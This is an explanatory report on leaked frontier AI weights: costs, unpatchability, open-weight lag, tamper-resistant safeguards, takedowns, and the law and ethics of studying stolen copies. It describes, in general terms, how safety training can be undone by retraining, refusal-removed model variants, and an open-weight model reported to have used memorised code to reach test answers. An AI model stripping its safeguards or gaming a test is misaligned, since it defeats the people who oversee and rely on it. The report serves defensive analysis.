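Some work on a model's internals takes few resources beyond those needed to run it. A simple probe, for instance, needs activations from only a few thousand examples. Kimi K3 has 93 layers, each of which passes on 7,168 numbers for every token. At two bytes per number, that is 1.33 megabytes per token, so 5,000 examples would take less than seven gigabytes if a researcher kept one token from each. A gradient search for jailbreaks needs more memory than ordinary use, but it doesn't need the running averages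 that take up so much memory in training.

A general map of the model's features is a much bigger undertaking. The researcher has to train a sparse autoencoder on activations from billions of tokens, and do this separately for each layer she wants to study. A billion tokens of Kimi K3's activations would fill 1.33 petabytes, or 1,330 terabytes. An autoencoder with a million features for one layer has

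2 × 7,168 × 1,000,000 ≈ 14 billion weights

since it needs one table of numbers to find the features and another to rebuild the activations from them. For all 93 layers, that makes 1.3 trillion weights, nearly half as many as the model itself.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope 2, a set of interpretability tools for its open-weight Gemma 3 models. To make it, the company stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained more than a trillion weights. At $20 a terabyte per month, roughly what large cloud companies have charged for ordinary storage, storing that much would cost about $2.2 million a month. The largest Gemma 3 model has 27 billion weights, about a hundredth as many as Kimi K3. A team with less money could study only a few layers, or recalculate activations as needed instead of storing them.

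Even with a large effort, researchers can explain only part of a model. In 2024 OpenAI trained an autoencoder with 16 million features on GPT-4. When the researchers replaced the model's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4 did about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power, so the features missed much of what the model used. In March 2025 Anthropic described a method for tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku arrives at an answer. The researchers got a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even those explanations covered only a fraction of the calculation.

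The tracing also took people a few hours per prompt, even for prompts of only a few dozen words. At three hours each, 1,000 prompts would take 3,000 hours, well over a year's work for one person. AI agents can probably do much of this now, so the labour may cost less than in 2025. It is less clear whether agents can explain a larger share of the model.

This weakens one of the main arguments for outside defenders to want a leaked copy. Having the weights makes this kind of research possible, but somebody still has to pay for it, and the auditing experiments give little reason to expect it to work better than careful questioning. Google's tools for studying Gemma are free to download, but researchers studying a leaked model would have to build their own, even though its developer may already have a set.

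### Whom the cost keeps out

The expense of running stolen models keeps them away from criminals to some extent. A teenager with a laptop can run a leaked ransomware builder but not Kimi K3. Renting a server for the model costs $1,800 a day, which would also put off people who only want to try it.

However, a successful ransomware gang could easily pay that, and might not have to. Criminals have long used other people's cloud accounts to mine cryptocurrency, and could use them to rent GPUs too. Not every criminal needs a server, because one person can run the stolen model and sell access, as legitimate providers do. A customer who shares a busy server pays for little more than the tokens they use. The cost therefore mostly reduces the number of people who run the model themselves. Investigators have fewer servers to look for as a result, but each server may serve many criminals.

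Cost is hardly an obstacle for a state that has stolen a frontier model. Full fine-tuning of Kimi K3 would barely fit on 22 servers, which would cost about £12 million at Scan's price, before networking and electricity. That is far less than GPT-4 reportedly cost to train. A government that can't buy NVIDIA's chips may have alternatives. IntuitionLabs cites a forecast that Chinese suppliers such as Huawei will provide more than half of the chips in China's AI servers in 2026. Engineers would have to adapt the stolen model to those chips, but a state can pay for that too.

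Small defenders have fewer ways to avoid the cost. A hospital or town council can't use stolen accounts, and it probably has nobody who knows how to set up an eight-GPU server. A reader of Hugging Face's disclosure asked whether Qwen 3.6, a model with 27 billion weights, would be good enough for such an organisation. At four bits per weight, it takes about 13.5 gigabytes and fits on one RTX 4090 gaming card, which Sarı lists at 48 cents an hour. Another reader replied that GLM-5.2 runs on four of NVIDIA's small desktop computers. Neither reader tested these set-ups on a real investigation. A small model can summarise logs, but it might not have worked out how the agent scrambled its data.

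The cost of running a model is most burdensome for organisations that seldom need one, because they would pay for a server that sits idle most of the time. A national response team or a security company with many clients could keep a server busy, and could use GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3 to analyse attacks for smaller organisations.

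## Why leaked weights cannot be patched or recalled

An exploit works only on machines with a particular flaw, and their owners can protect themselves with a patch even if nobody finds the attacker. Someone who has a model's weights can run it without exploiting any flaw. The developer can retrain the official model, add filters or withdraw a version, but none of this changes the thief's copy.

### Patches spread while the copy stays the same

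Suppose that every 30 days, half of the machines that still lack a patch receive it. The share left after t days is

share unpatched = (1/2)^(t/30)

which comes to 50 percent after 30 days, 25 percent after 60 and 12.5 percent after 90. An exploit that worked on every machine at the start now works on one in eight. A leaked model can do as much on day 90 as it could on the first day.

A half-life of 30 days is realistic for companies that look after their computers. In 2009 the security company Qualys reported about that figure for critical flaws on its customers' systems. Over longer periods, though, the formula far underestimates how many machines stay vulnerable. Microsoft patched the flaw behind EternalBlue in March 2017, but millions of machines were still vulnerable 600 days later, in November 2018. The formula predicts that only one in a million would remain, or about a thousand even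 if a billion had been vulnerable at first.

Some machines get updates within days and others never do, perhaps because nobody maintains them or because an update might break the equipment they control. If 5 percent of machines never receive the patch and the rest follow the formula, 16.9 percent are still vulnerable after 90 days. So a patch keeps reducing the number of vulnerable machines but doesn't end the danger from an exploit.

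A leaked model's ability can rise if the thief fine-tunes the model or gives it better tools. It can also fall a little, because the model's knowledge of software stops where its training data stops. Irregular, a company that tests the hacking abilities of AI models, asked the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to find flaws planted in open-source programs. In about 80 percent of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training, according to Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026). A stolen model will probably lose some of this advantage as software changes, though it can still read the new code.

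### How long a stolen model stays ahead

A leaked model matters much less once anyone can download an equally capable one. How soon that happens depends on how long open-weight models take to match earlier closed models, a lag that several groups have measured.

The research group Epoch AI, which combines many tests into one index of ability, found that open-weight models have lagged closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in ability is about as large as the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, includes an estimate from October 2025 of about three months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on hacking skills alone.

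The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) assessed GLM-5.2, the model Hugging Face used in its investigation. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The newest figure comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which uses a public index that puts old and new models on one scale.

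| Estimate | Open-weight model | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Leading models, on average | Overall ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Leading models, on average | Overall ability | 4 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Overall ability | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Overall ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking skills | About 4 months |
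| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Hacking skills | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking skills | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Overall ability | 93 days |

These estimates disagree partly because the tests differ. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in CAISI's general evaluation but only five on AISI's short hacking tasks. The estimates also depend on the date of measurement. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind by 3 December because no better open-weight model had come out in those 29 days. For planning, four to seven months is a reasonable estimate for hacking skills, but it is likely to be wrong for some tasks.

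If someone had stolen Claude Opus 4.6 on the day Anthropic released it in February 2026, they would have had an advantage in hacking over users of open-weight models for about four months. That advantage would have ended on 16 June, when Z.ai published GLM-5.2, which CAISI found had similar hacking skills. CAISI also put GLM-5.2 at about the same overall level as GPT-5.2, so a thief who had taken GPT-5.2 in December 2025 for its general ability would have kept their lead for six months.

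A thief can gain more time by stealing the model before the developer releases it. If L is the lag and u is the time between the theft and the release, then

thief's lead = L + u

If the lag is four months and a model is stolen two months before release, the thief has a six-month lead. If the developer takes five months to notice the theft, only one month of that lead remains when defenders learn of it. Raschka warns that companies may reach a given level privately before they release a model, so the published lags probably understate what a thief inside a developer's network could gain. Banerjee, in *Why Steal Model Weights?*, also sees more value in stealing an unreleased model, especially one that speeds up AI research.

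A lead can also last longer for some tasks than for others. AISI tests models on a simulated company network where a complete attack takes 32 steps, or roughly 20 hours for a human expert. GLM-5.2 got only about as far in this test as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released in November 2025. Our imaginary thief with Opus 4.6 might therefore still have been ahead in long attacks after June, although AISI considers this evidence weaker because it comes from few simulated networks.

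In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) tested Kimi K3 on the same network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the strongest American models. A separate test used 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. The strongest models developed an exploit that could run code of the attacker's choice for 20 of the flaws on average, and Kimi K3 did so for none. A model a few months behind can therefore fail every time at a difficult task that the strongest models finish about half the time.

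New US chip controls and better defences against distillation could widen Chinese models' lag to up to nine months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Banerjee argues that stolen weights aren't worth much extra if open-weight models trail by only a couple of months. If so, a longer lag would make theft more attractive.

AISI describes the lag as time to prepare. Defenders who can use the best closed models have some months to find and fix weaknesses before equally strong models become available without safeguards. A thief has the stolen model immediately, so defenders lose that time against the thief. They may keep working to the old timetable because they don't know about the theft.

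### Catching up doesn't end the harm

When open-weight models match a stolen model, the thief loses an advantage over other people who use AI, but the victims are no safer. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, and Anthropic's tests found it comparable to Claude Mythos Preview on some exploit-writing tasks, according to Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*. Irregular gave GLM-5.3 a set of 13 simulated attacks. It refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. If a gang had stolen Mythos Preview in April, many others would have had access to similar capabilities by the autumn, and a hospital with weak security would have faced more possible attackers.

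The harm that a leak adds shrinks as open-weight models catch up with the stolen one, because a criminal could do most of the same things with a lawful download. The total harm that people do with models of that strength can rise at the same time. The added harm is the relevant figure for a developer deciding how much to spend on security, but a hospital has to defend itself against the total.

Criminals may even abandon the stolen copy for a cheaper model. In AISI's comparison, a 100-million-token run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices. A thief doesn't pay Anthropic's prices but needs a large server. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a home graphics card match the best models within a year. If that still holds, people who could never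 have run the leaked model will eventually have access to its abilities.

Harm done with a stolen model remains after open-weight models catch up. If the model helped someone steal a database in the second month after the leak, the data is still stolen when a comparable open-weight model comes out in the fourth.

### Fixing what the model could attack

A leaked model also becomes less dangerous as defenders fix the weaknesses it could exploit. This may already be happening on a large scale. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported that disclosures of software flaws spiked after Claude Mythos appeared, which it took as a sign that AI was finding many of them. Once a maker fixes a flaw, neither the stolen model nor any other model or human attacker can exploit it on updated machines.

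A fix can show an attacker where the flaw is. Firefox's source code is public, so a security fix can be visible there before users receive the update. In an October 2026 report, Epoch AI showed that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits for six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. The victim only had to click a link. In the patching formula above, that puts the exploit at day zero or earlier, when every machine is still vulnerable, whereas WannaCry came two months after the patch.

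Defenders can limit what a leaked model can do, but only if they deliver updates faster than they used to. Software makers could shorten the time between publishing a fix and shipping it, or keep the fix private until the update is ready. Organisations could disconnect machines they can't update from the rest of the network. Defenders can take all of these steps without knowing whether a theft has taken place, which matters because they usually won't know.

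Other kinds of misuse have no direct equivalent of a patch. A company can still make stolen passwords less useful by giving its staff physical security keys, and firms that make DNA to order can screen orders. But if a model can give dangerous help in biology, a software update won't make its answers obsolete, because facts about poisons and diseases remain true. Defenders have to rely on controlling materials and on being ready to detect and treat an outbreak.

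### Safeguards that stay in the weights

A developer cannot add safeguards to a stolen copy, so any protection has to be in the weights before they leak. Most of the research concerns open-weight models, whose developers know from the start that strangers will have the weights. A closed developer could use the same methods in case its own weights leak.

Filtering dangerous information out of the training data can keep a model from learning it, and so from revealing it later. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues removed documents related to biological threats from the training data and trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch. The filtering took less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training. The models learned much less about the dangerous subjects than models trained on unfiltered data, and did about as well on others. The researchers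 then tried to teach them the missing knowledge, using up to 10,000 training steps (each a small adjustment of the weights) and 300 million tokens of relevant text. The filtered models resisted this training more than ten times longer than models with earlier defences.

That is probably the best result so far. Casper and colleagues discuss it at length, including its weaknesses, in their 2026 survey of open-weight safety, which O'Brien co-wrote. The filter discarded many harmless documents. The filtered models could also answer dangerous questions when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answers, so a thief who connects the stolen model to a search engine might recover some of what the filter removed. A model that lacks this knowledge may search less skilfully than one that has it, as human beginners do, but Casper and colleagues found no test of this in large models.

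Filtering doesn't always work, either. Another group found a version of it ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss. According to the survey, filtering works best on whole fields of science or engineering and does little about narrow topics or general tendencies, such as a readiness to insult people. It is unclear whether filtering could limit hacking, since attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. Removing that knowledge would make a leaked model less dangerous, but it would also make the developer's product much less useful to customers' security teams.

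Developers can also train a finished model so that later changes weaken its safeguards less. Ordinary safety training often fails within a few dozen steps of hostile retraining. Researchers who design tougher methods often report that these survive retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But when other researchers attack the same methods, the best last only several hundred steps, according to Casper and colleagues. Some methods that last longer damage the model's general knowledge or fluency.

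Several hundred training steps would not be much of an obstacle, since even thousands may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, according to the survey, though a frontier-size model would cost more. The survey expresses doubt that anyone can yet build in enough resistance to seriously hinder misuse. Finding suitable training data might be harder for an attacker, but nobody knows how much of a delay that would cause.

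Some proposals would make the file useless away from its owner's machines. One would tie the model to particular secure chips. Casper and colleagues consider this for the early stages of an open release and doubt that it is practical, because every user would need special hardware. This objection is weaker for a closed developer, which runs the model on machines it owns or rents. Another proposal would use homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. The survey found that existing systems can handle models with tens of millions of weights, while Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion.

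A more modest step is to find out in advance what a thief could do with the model. The survey's 16 open problems include how to test a model after deliberate tampering, and it identifies only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer published such a test before release. Developers of closed models have as much reason to run one. If the altered model is far more dangerous than the official version, securing the weights deserves more spending, and the developer could warn governments more precisely after a theft.

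### Takedowns and hosting bans

After a public leak, the developer can ask websites to remove the weights and links to them. Meta did this in 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice about a program that downloaded the leaked LLaMA models, but the torrent kept circulating. After the "miqu" leak, Mistral's Arthur Mensch suggested in a comment that the uploader might consider giving credit, and did not demand that Hugging Face delete the file. Neither case shows what a determined developer could achieve if the large hosting companies cooperated.

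A takedown makes a model harder to find but doesn't delete the copies people have already downloaded, and Casper and colleagues know of no reliable way to stop people using and sharing those copies. Hosting sites also have trouble finding forbidden models among the enormous number that users upload. They can block an exact copy by its hash, but not a version that someone has converted or retrained, and popular models have many such versions. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under one common label for versions with refusals removed, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

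Takedowns have a slightly better chance against a leaked frontier model than against malware because the model is so large. A home connection that uploads 100 megabits a second would take about 35 hours to send one complete copy of Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes. If websites remove the links and investigators find the uploader within that time, perhaps nobody else gets the whole file. Once several people have it, they can keep sharing it without the original uploader. But a thief with a rented server could finish in a few hours, so the developer would have to act on the first day.

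Bans on running the model may achieve more than bans on the file, since most people would have to use it through someone else's service. Established companies would probably not offer it, because they could lose customers and face lawsuits. That would keep the stolen copy away from many casual users. Such bans would do little against a criminal service on hijacked machines, and a cloud company may not know what software a customer runs on a rented server. Police can seize a criminal's server, as they did with LockBit's, but the service can return elsewhere if anyone kept a copy of the weights. If the theft is secret, there may be no public file or known service to act against.

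Takedowns also hinder defensive research. Criminals ignore removal notices that security companies and universities obey, so the first people to lose access are those who might have found something useful. The permanence that makes a leak dangerous is an advantage in a lawful open-weight model because, as AISI notes, no provider can change or withdraw the model once someone depends on it.

### Where findings can still change something

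In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, signed a letter against banning open-weight models, arguing that open weights help people find and fix vulnerabilities. According to CBS News, Dario Amodei replied that open weights could just as easily make safeguards harder to develop. For a leaked model, the companies' argument applies to flaws in other software, which can still be fixed, but not to flaws in the stolen copy.

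Research on a leaked copy is therefore most valuable when it leads someone to change something outside that copy, such as a web browser or the official model. Realistic measurements of what the stolen model can do are also valuable, because other organisations can use them to judge how urgently they need to protect themselves. CAISI and AISI publish success rates of this kind but not the exploits their test models wrote, and outside defenders could do the same.

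A researcher who studies the model without such a change in mind may still learn something about how AI works, but she should be more careful about publishing it because she can't take it back. With a software flaw, she can wait for the patch, and the longer she waits, the fewer people her article puts at risk. The leaked copy can't be patched, so a method that makes it more capable will be as useful to the thief in a year as it is today.

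Waiting until open-weight models catch up with the leaked model would solve only part of the problem. By then, a method that works only on the leaked model would add little to what criminals can already do. But many methods work on several models, and one that also improved the new open-weight models would be useful to far more people than the original thief.

The same caution applies to files and tools. If a team compressed a leaked model to run on cheaper hardware and posted it to help small organisations analyse attacks, criminals who couldn't afford to run the original could use it too. Even if the team deleted its post the next morning, other people might already have copies.

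## Law, ethics and authorised access

Security companies routinely study leaked malware, whose authors are in no position to sue them, but the company that owns a leaked frontier model could sue. An outside defender who finds a copy therefore first has to ask whether she may download it. No court seems to have decided this for a large AI model, so lawyers have to reason from older cases about other kinds of secrets. Those cases suggest that downloading the file could itself be unlawful, at least while few people have it.

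### Trade secrets in the United States

A trade secret is information that is valuable because others don't know it and that its owner has made reasonable efforts to keep secret. The weights of a closed model fit this description well. Stealing them is misappropriation, the legal term for wrongly taking or using a secret. In California, a person also commits misappropriation by acquiring, using or disclosing a secret if they knew, or had reason to know, that someone else had obtained it by improper means (*DVD Copy Control v. Bunner*, Supreme Court of California, 2003). Federal law has nearly the same rule.

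A researcher who downloads a torrent advertised as stolen Claude or GPT weights would find it hard to deny knowing where they came from. She could be liable for acquiring the file even if she never published anything about it.

Both laws permit reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished product was made. The federal definition in the U.S. Code (2021) excludes it from improper means, along with "any other lawful means of acquisition". This exclusion protects a researcher who takes a model apart only if she acquired the model lawfully. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Resource Manual 1136 Defenses* quotes a statement to that effect from the congressional debate of 1996. It adds that defendants can't escape liability by showing that they could have discovered the secret through reverse engineering. Someone who stole a model therefore could not defend herself by arguing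 that a customer might eventually have learned much the same from the official service.

The U.S. Code's *Protection of Trade Secrets* has separate sections for criminal theft and civil proceedings. The criminal section also covers people who knowingly receive or possess a stolen secret, but prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than the owner, and knew or intended that this would injure the owner. A university team that writes a security warning probably has no such intent, though a company that builds a leaked model into a product it sells might. In a civil case, the developer wouldn't have to prove either point.

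### When a leaked secret is no longer secret

The most useful precedent concerns a program for playing DVDs. Film companies encrypted their discs and licensed the decryption method only to manufacturers who promised to keep it confidential. In October 1999 a program called DeCSS, which removed the encryption, appeared online. Its Norwegian author had apparently worked out the method from a licensed product whose terms forbade reverse engineering. Andrew Bunner, a part-time user of the Linux operating system, put the program on his website so that other Linux users could watch their discs. The industry's licensing body sued him and many others that December, and a trial judge ordered them to stop disclosing the program.

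The Supreme Court of California held in 2003 that such an order was compatible with free speech if the trial judge had applied trade secret law correctly, and sent the case back to a lower court to check whether he had. The California Court of Appeal's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Andrew Bunner* (2004) found that the evidence didn't support the order and reversed it. The film industry's lawyers had sent 66 letters demanding removal, but only about 25 of the sites had come down. By the time of the lawsuit, hundreds of sites had posted the program. Protesters later handed out disks at the courthouse and printed parts of the code on T-shirts.

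The judges reasoned that an order against disclosure can't protect a secret that no longer exists. They also rejected the idea that everyone who republishes widely available information is liable simply because they know it was obtained unethically. They pointed out that, after a well-publicised leak, that rule could make the general public liable for passing the information on. The person who first took the secret may still owe damages.

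The Bunner decision has limits that matter for leaked weights. The judges were reviewing a preliminary order, and they stressed that they had not finally decided whether the method was still secret or whether Bunner had misappropriated it. Nobody had shown when he posted the program. The judges also wrote that publishing a secret on the internet doesn't necessarily destroy it if the publication is obscure, brief or otherwise limited, so that competitors and others who could profit from the information don't generally learn of it. In *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, the computer scientists Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025) remark in passing that the law can't protect ownership of a model once it leaks, but the Bunner decision doesn't establish so broad a rule.

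It is unsettled how widely a leaked frontier model would have to spread before a court stopped treating it as a trade secret. DeCSS fit on a diskette, while a leaked model may fill more than a terabyte, so fewer people would have a complete copy in the first week. But the competitors who would gain most from the weights have the bandwidth and hardware to download and run them. A copy that circulates only in a closed forum is probably still a trade secret. Defensive research would be most useful in the first days of a leak, when it is legally riskier than after the file has spread widely.

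### Copyright and the policy on security research

US copyright protects original works, and a federal appeals court confirmed in 2025, in a case about a computer-generated picture, that a work needs a human author. Engineers choose a model's training data and design its training process, but they don't choose the individual weights. Courts haven't settled whether the engineers' choices make the weights a human work. Meta's copyright notice over the leaked LLaMA models didn't lead to a ruling on this question.

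If copyright does protect weights, a researcher who downloads them makes a copy and would have to rely on fair use, the rule that permits some copying without permission. American courts have accepted copying a program to analyse it. In the leading case, from 1992, the company had bought the game cartridges it studied, and a judge might be less generous to a researcher who knew the weights were stolen.

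A defender with a leaked model could face claims from the developer and from authors whose works the weights may contain. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model runs a similar risk from authors. In November 2025, a London judge held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an infringing copy of the pictures it was trained on. A week later, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models did contain copies of song lyrics they could reproduce.

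In 2022 the US Department of Justice told federal prosecutors not to bring charges over good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against breaking into computers. *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw. The researcher must try to avoid harm and use the results mainly to make that class of device or service safer. Someone who finds flaws to extort money from the owners doesn't qualify.

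The policy in the *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* section of the U.S. Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors is of little use to someone studying a leaked model. If she runs the model on her own computer, she isn't breaking into anyone else's, so she hardly needs protection from this law. The trade secret and copyright claims she does have to worry about fall outside it. The policy also guides only federal prosecutors and doesn't stop a company from suing. It might matter if she entered a thief's server to fetch the file, but it is doubtful that copying a stolen model would count as testing or correcting a flaw in that server. The policy was still in the manual in May 2026.

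### Europe and the United Kingdom

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 similarly makes it unlawful to acquire, use or disclose a secret if the person knew, or should have known, that it came from someone who was using or disclosing it unlawfully. The directive lets people study and test a product that they lawfully possess or that someone has made available to the public. A court would probably read "made available to the public" as covering only products that the owner has released, but the point is unsettled, and a defender might argue that a model on a public torrent also qualifies.

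The directive also has exceptions that the US statutes lack in this form. They cover people who exercise freedom of expression, reveal wrongdoing in the public interest, or protect another interest that the law recognises. A defender who found proof in a leaked copy that the developer had hidden a dangerous fault would have a fair case under these exceptions, but one who only wanted a better tool for reading logs would not. National courts apply the directive, so the result could differ between countries.

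Britain kept the directive's rules and also has an older law of confidence. People who receive information they know is confidential must normally keep it confidential. That duty can end when the information becomes widely known. In 1988 the House of Lords refused to stop newspapers from reporting on *Spycatcher*, a former intelligence officer's memoir, because it was already on sale abroad. British judges may also allow disclosure in the public interest. Britain's copyright law protects some computer-generated works that have no human author. This might help a developer, but it is unclear whether weights count as such a work.

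Sharing a copy carries an additional risk in Britain, because the Computer Misuse Act makes it an offence to supply a program or data believing that someone is likely to use it to break into computers. A researcher who posts a model with strong hacking capabilities for her colleagues to download might commit this offence, even if she could defend having her own copy.

Several countries have given security researchers more legal protection. Belgium has allowed people to look for flaws in computer systems without the owner's permission since 2023, if they follow certain rules and report what they find. Portugal added a similar exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. That month the British security minister, Dan Jarvis, said his government was working on a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws. In January 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that pay outsiders for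 finding flaws, published a standard commitment that companies can adopt, promising not to take legal action over good-faith testing of their AI systems.

All of these measures cover testing a system that someone else runs, and none solves the legal problem of holding stolen weights. Marcello Ienca, who studies the ethics of technology, told ETH News in *We have to ask ourselves what to do with hacked data* that some countries might treat downloading hacked data as possessing stolen property, though he knew of no scientist who had faced charges for it. However, he was mainly discussing personal data, and the developer of a frontier model has far more money at stake than the users of a hacked website.

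### What the ethics literature adds

Ienca and Effy Vayena point out in the preprint *Is it ethical to use hacked data in scientific research?* (2021) that the law doesn't settle whether research on stolen material is right. They consider such studies lawful on the face of it, because the researchers took no part in the hack and the data was already public. Their view of the law fits leaked emails better than leaked weights, since trade secret law can apply to someone who knowingly acquires what another person stole.

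Ienca and Vayena consider research with hacked data unethical by default, according to EPFL's *Can responsible research be done with hacked data?* They allow exceptions when a formal review finds that the benefits outweigh the risks. They wrote their six conditions for such research with private personal information in mind, but most of them also apply to model weights.

| Condition | What it would mean for leaked weights |
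|---|---|
| Be open about where the data came from | Say how the copy was found and checked, without directing others to it |
| Respect privacy | Don't publish personal details that the model repeats from its training data |
| Put nobody at greater risk | Consider the people whom a misused model could harm |
| Have a high scientific and social benefit | Name the product or decision that a finding could change |
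| Have no other way to reach the goal | Try the developer, a government institute and open-weight models first |
| Get approval from an ethics committee | Ask for a review even though no people are taking part in the experiment |

The last condition may be difficult to meet. Many committees review only research on human subjects, so they might declare a study of weights exempt. In *Ethical issues in research using datasets of illicit origin*, Thomas, Pastrana and colleagues (2017) argue that this test is too narrow and that a committee should review any research that could harm people. They examined 28 publications on stolen or leaked material. Two had a committee's approval because they also involved surveys or similar work, and two had an exemption. The other 24 didn't mention a committee. None of the work they found on malware source code discussed ethics or law.

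Thomas and colleagues also note that committees generally consider harm to people and the environment but not to companies. An ethics review would therefore give little weight to a developer's lost revenue, which would be central in court. Dittrich and Kenneally (2012) take a broader view in *The Menlo Report*, their guidelines for computer security research, and ask researchers to identify everyone the work could affect, including system owners and criminals who might read the results. Their four principles are respect for persons, beneficence (limiting harm and increasing benefit), justice, and respect for law and the public interest. Respect for law includes respecting intellectual property.

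It is easier to seek consent to study a leaked model than most other stolen data. Nobody can ask hundreds of thousands of people for permission to study their leaked passwords, but a leaked model has one owner, who is easy to contact. A researcher therefore needs a good reason not to ask. She might have one if she suspects the developer of concealing the fault she wants to study.

Thomas and colleagues write that research can occasionally be illegal and still ethical. They expect researchers who do such work to be open about it and to have a committee's approval, and they expect both the researchers and their institution to accept the consequences. Few universities would accept a lawsuit from a leading AI company for the sake of one study.

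### Whether a defender should use the copy

Defenders who want to use a leaked copy can argue that it is already public, so one more user does no harm. Thomas and colleagues found similar reasoning in much of the research on stolen passwords. They reply that public data can still cause new harm if researchers do something new with it. For leaked weights, that might mean publishing a better way to remove the model's refusals. The argument has some force after a wide public leak, provided that the researcher does not share harmful methods, but none when only a few dozen people have the copy.

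Torrent programs normally upload parts of a file to other users while downloading it. Unless a researcher downloading leaked weights turns this off, she will be helping to distribute the model, which is worse both legally and ethically than only having a copy.

Opponents of research on stolen weights worry that it would reward the theft. When someone stole the database of Patreon, a site through which people support artists, two researchers who were already studying the site decided not to use the stolen data. They feared legitimising the crime, and they could gather what they needed from Patreon's public pages. A state or a ransomware gang steals a model to use it and won't care whether academics approve. An employee who thinks all models should be open might care, especially if earlier leaks had led to admiring papers. Trading for a copy creates a more direct incentive. Members of a closed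 forum may demand money or another stolen file in return, and a defender who agreed would be rewarding the theft, which is reason enough to refuse.

Researchers who appeal to public benefit usually need to describe that benefit in more detail than they do. Thomas and colleagues accept that using material criminals already have may be ethical if it reduces harm without creating more. They accept necessity as a justification only when the benefit is large enough and the research adds no harm. Auditing experiments on other models have not shown that examining the weights reliably works better than careful questioning, so a general hope of finding something is a weak reason to override the owner's wishes. A plan to measure how well the stolen model attacks hospital software is a stronger reason. Even then, the developer or a government institute could run the same test on the original, so the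 outside defender should first find out whether one of them will.

The last objection is that every further copy is another one to lose. Suppose that n people each have a probability q of letting the file out within a year, independently of one another. The chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

If five holders each have an independent 5 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak is 22.6 percent. A sixth holder raises it to 26.5 percent. University networks are unlikely to be better protected than the developers' own. If the weights are already on a public torrent, though, an extra copy in a locked laboratory adds hardly any risk.

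After a wide public leak, a small number of well-equipped teams would have a reasonable ethical case for studying the copy. They should ask the developer first, keep the file encrypted and offline, and decide in advance when to delete it. *The Menlo Report* recommends destroying risky data after the research ends and others have had a reasonable period to check the results. The teams could publish measurements and keep the material to themselves, as one group did with its analysis of 151 pieces of malware. They would still be taking a legal risk. *Ethical conundrums* (2025), a case study of research on far-right extremism, also accepts hacked data in some circumstances and asks researchers to keep re-examining the ethics as they work.

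If a copy is in limited circulation, it is better to report it and leave it alone. Downloading it would probably be misappropriation and would increase the number of people who could leak it. An exception might be reasonable if the developer or the police asked a defender to obtain the file.

### Authorised ways to get the same findings

The strongest practical argument against using a leaked copy is that researchers could often answer the same question through lawful access. Thomas and colleagues describe two arrangements for sensitive data that would suit weights well. Researchers can visit the institution that holds the data, or send it their code and receive the results. A developer could use either arrangement to let outsiders run gradient searches and read activations without giving them the file.

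Government institutes currently come closest to this. The UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation test leading models under agreements with their developers. In September 2025 Anthropic said it had given both institutes details of how its safeguards worked and versions of its models without them. As far as is publicly known, neither institute holds the weights of a leading closed model. Other defenders learn only what the institutes publish, and the institutes leave out details that would help attackers.

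Independent evaluators depend more on each developer's goodwill. Companies that signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI agreed to give some evaluators free access to their most capable models, including versions with the fewest safeguards. They can provide this access over a network without sharing the weights. They also promised not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules. Daily Sabah reported that Jared Kaplan of Anthropic has called for developers to open their internal systems to independent evaluators. His call suggests that such access is still unusual.

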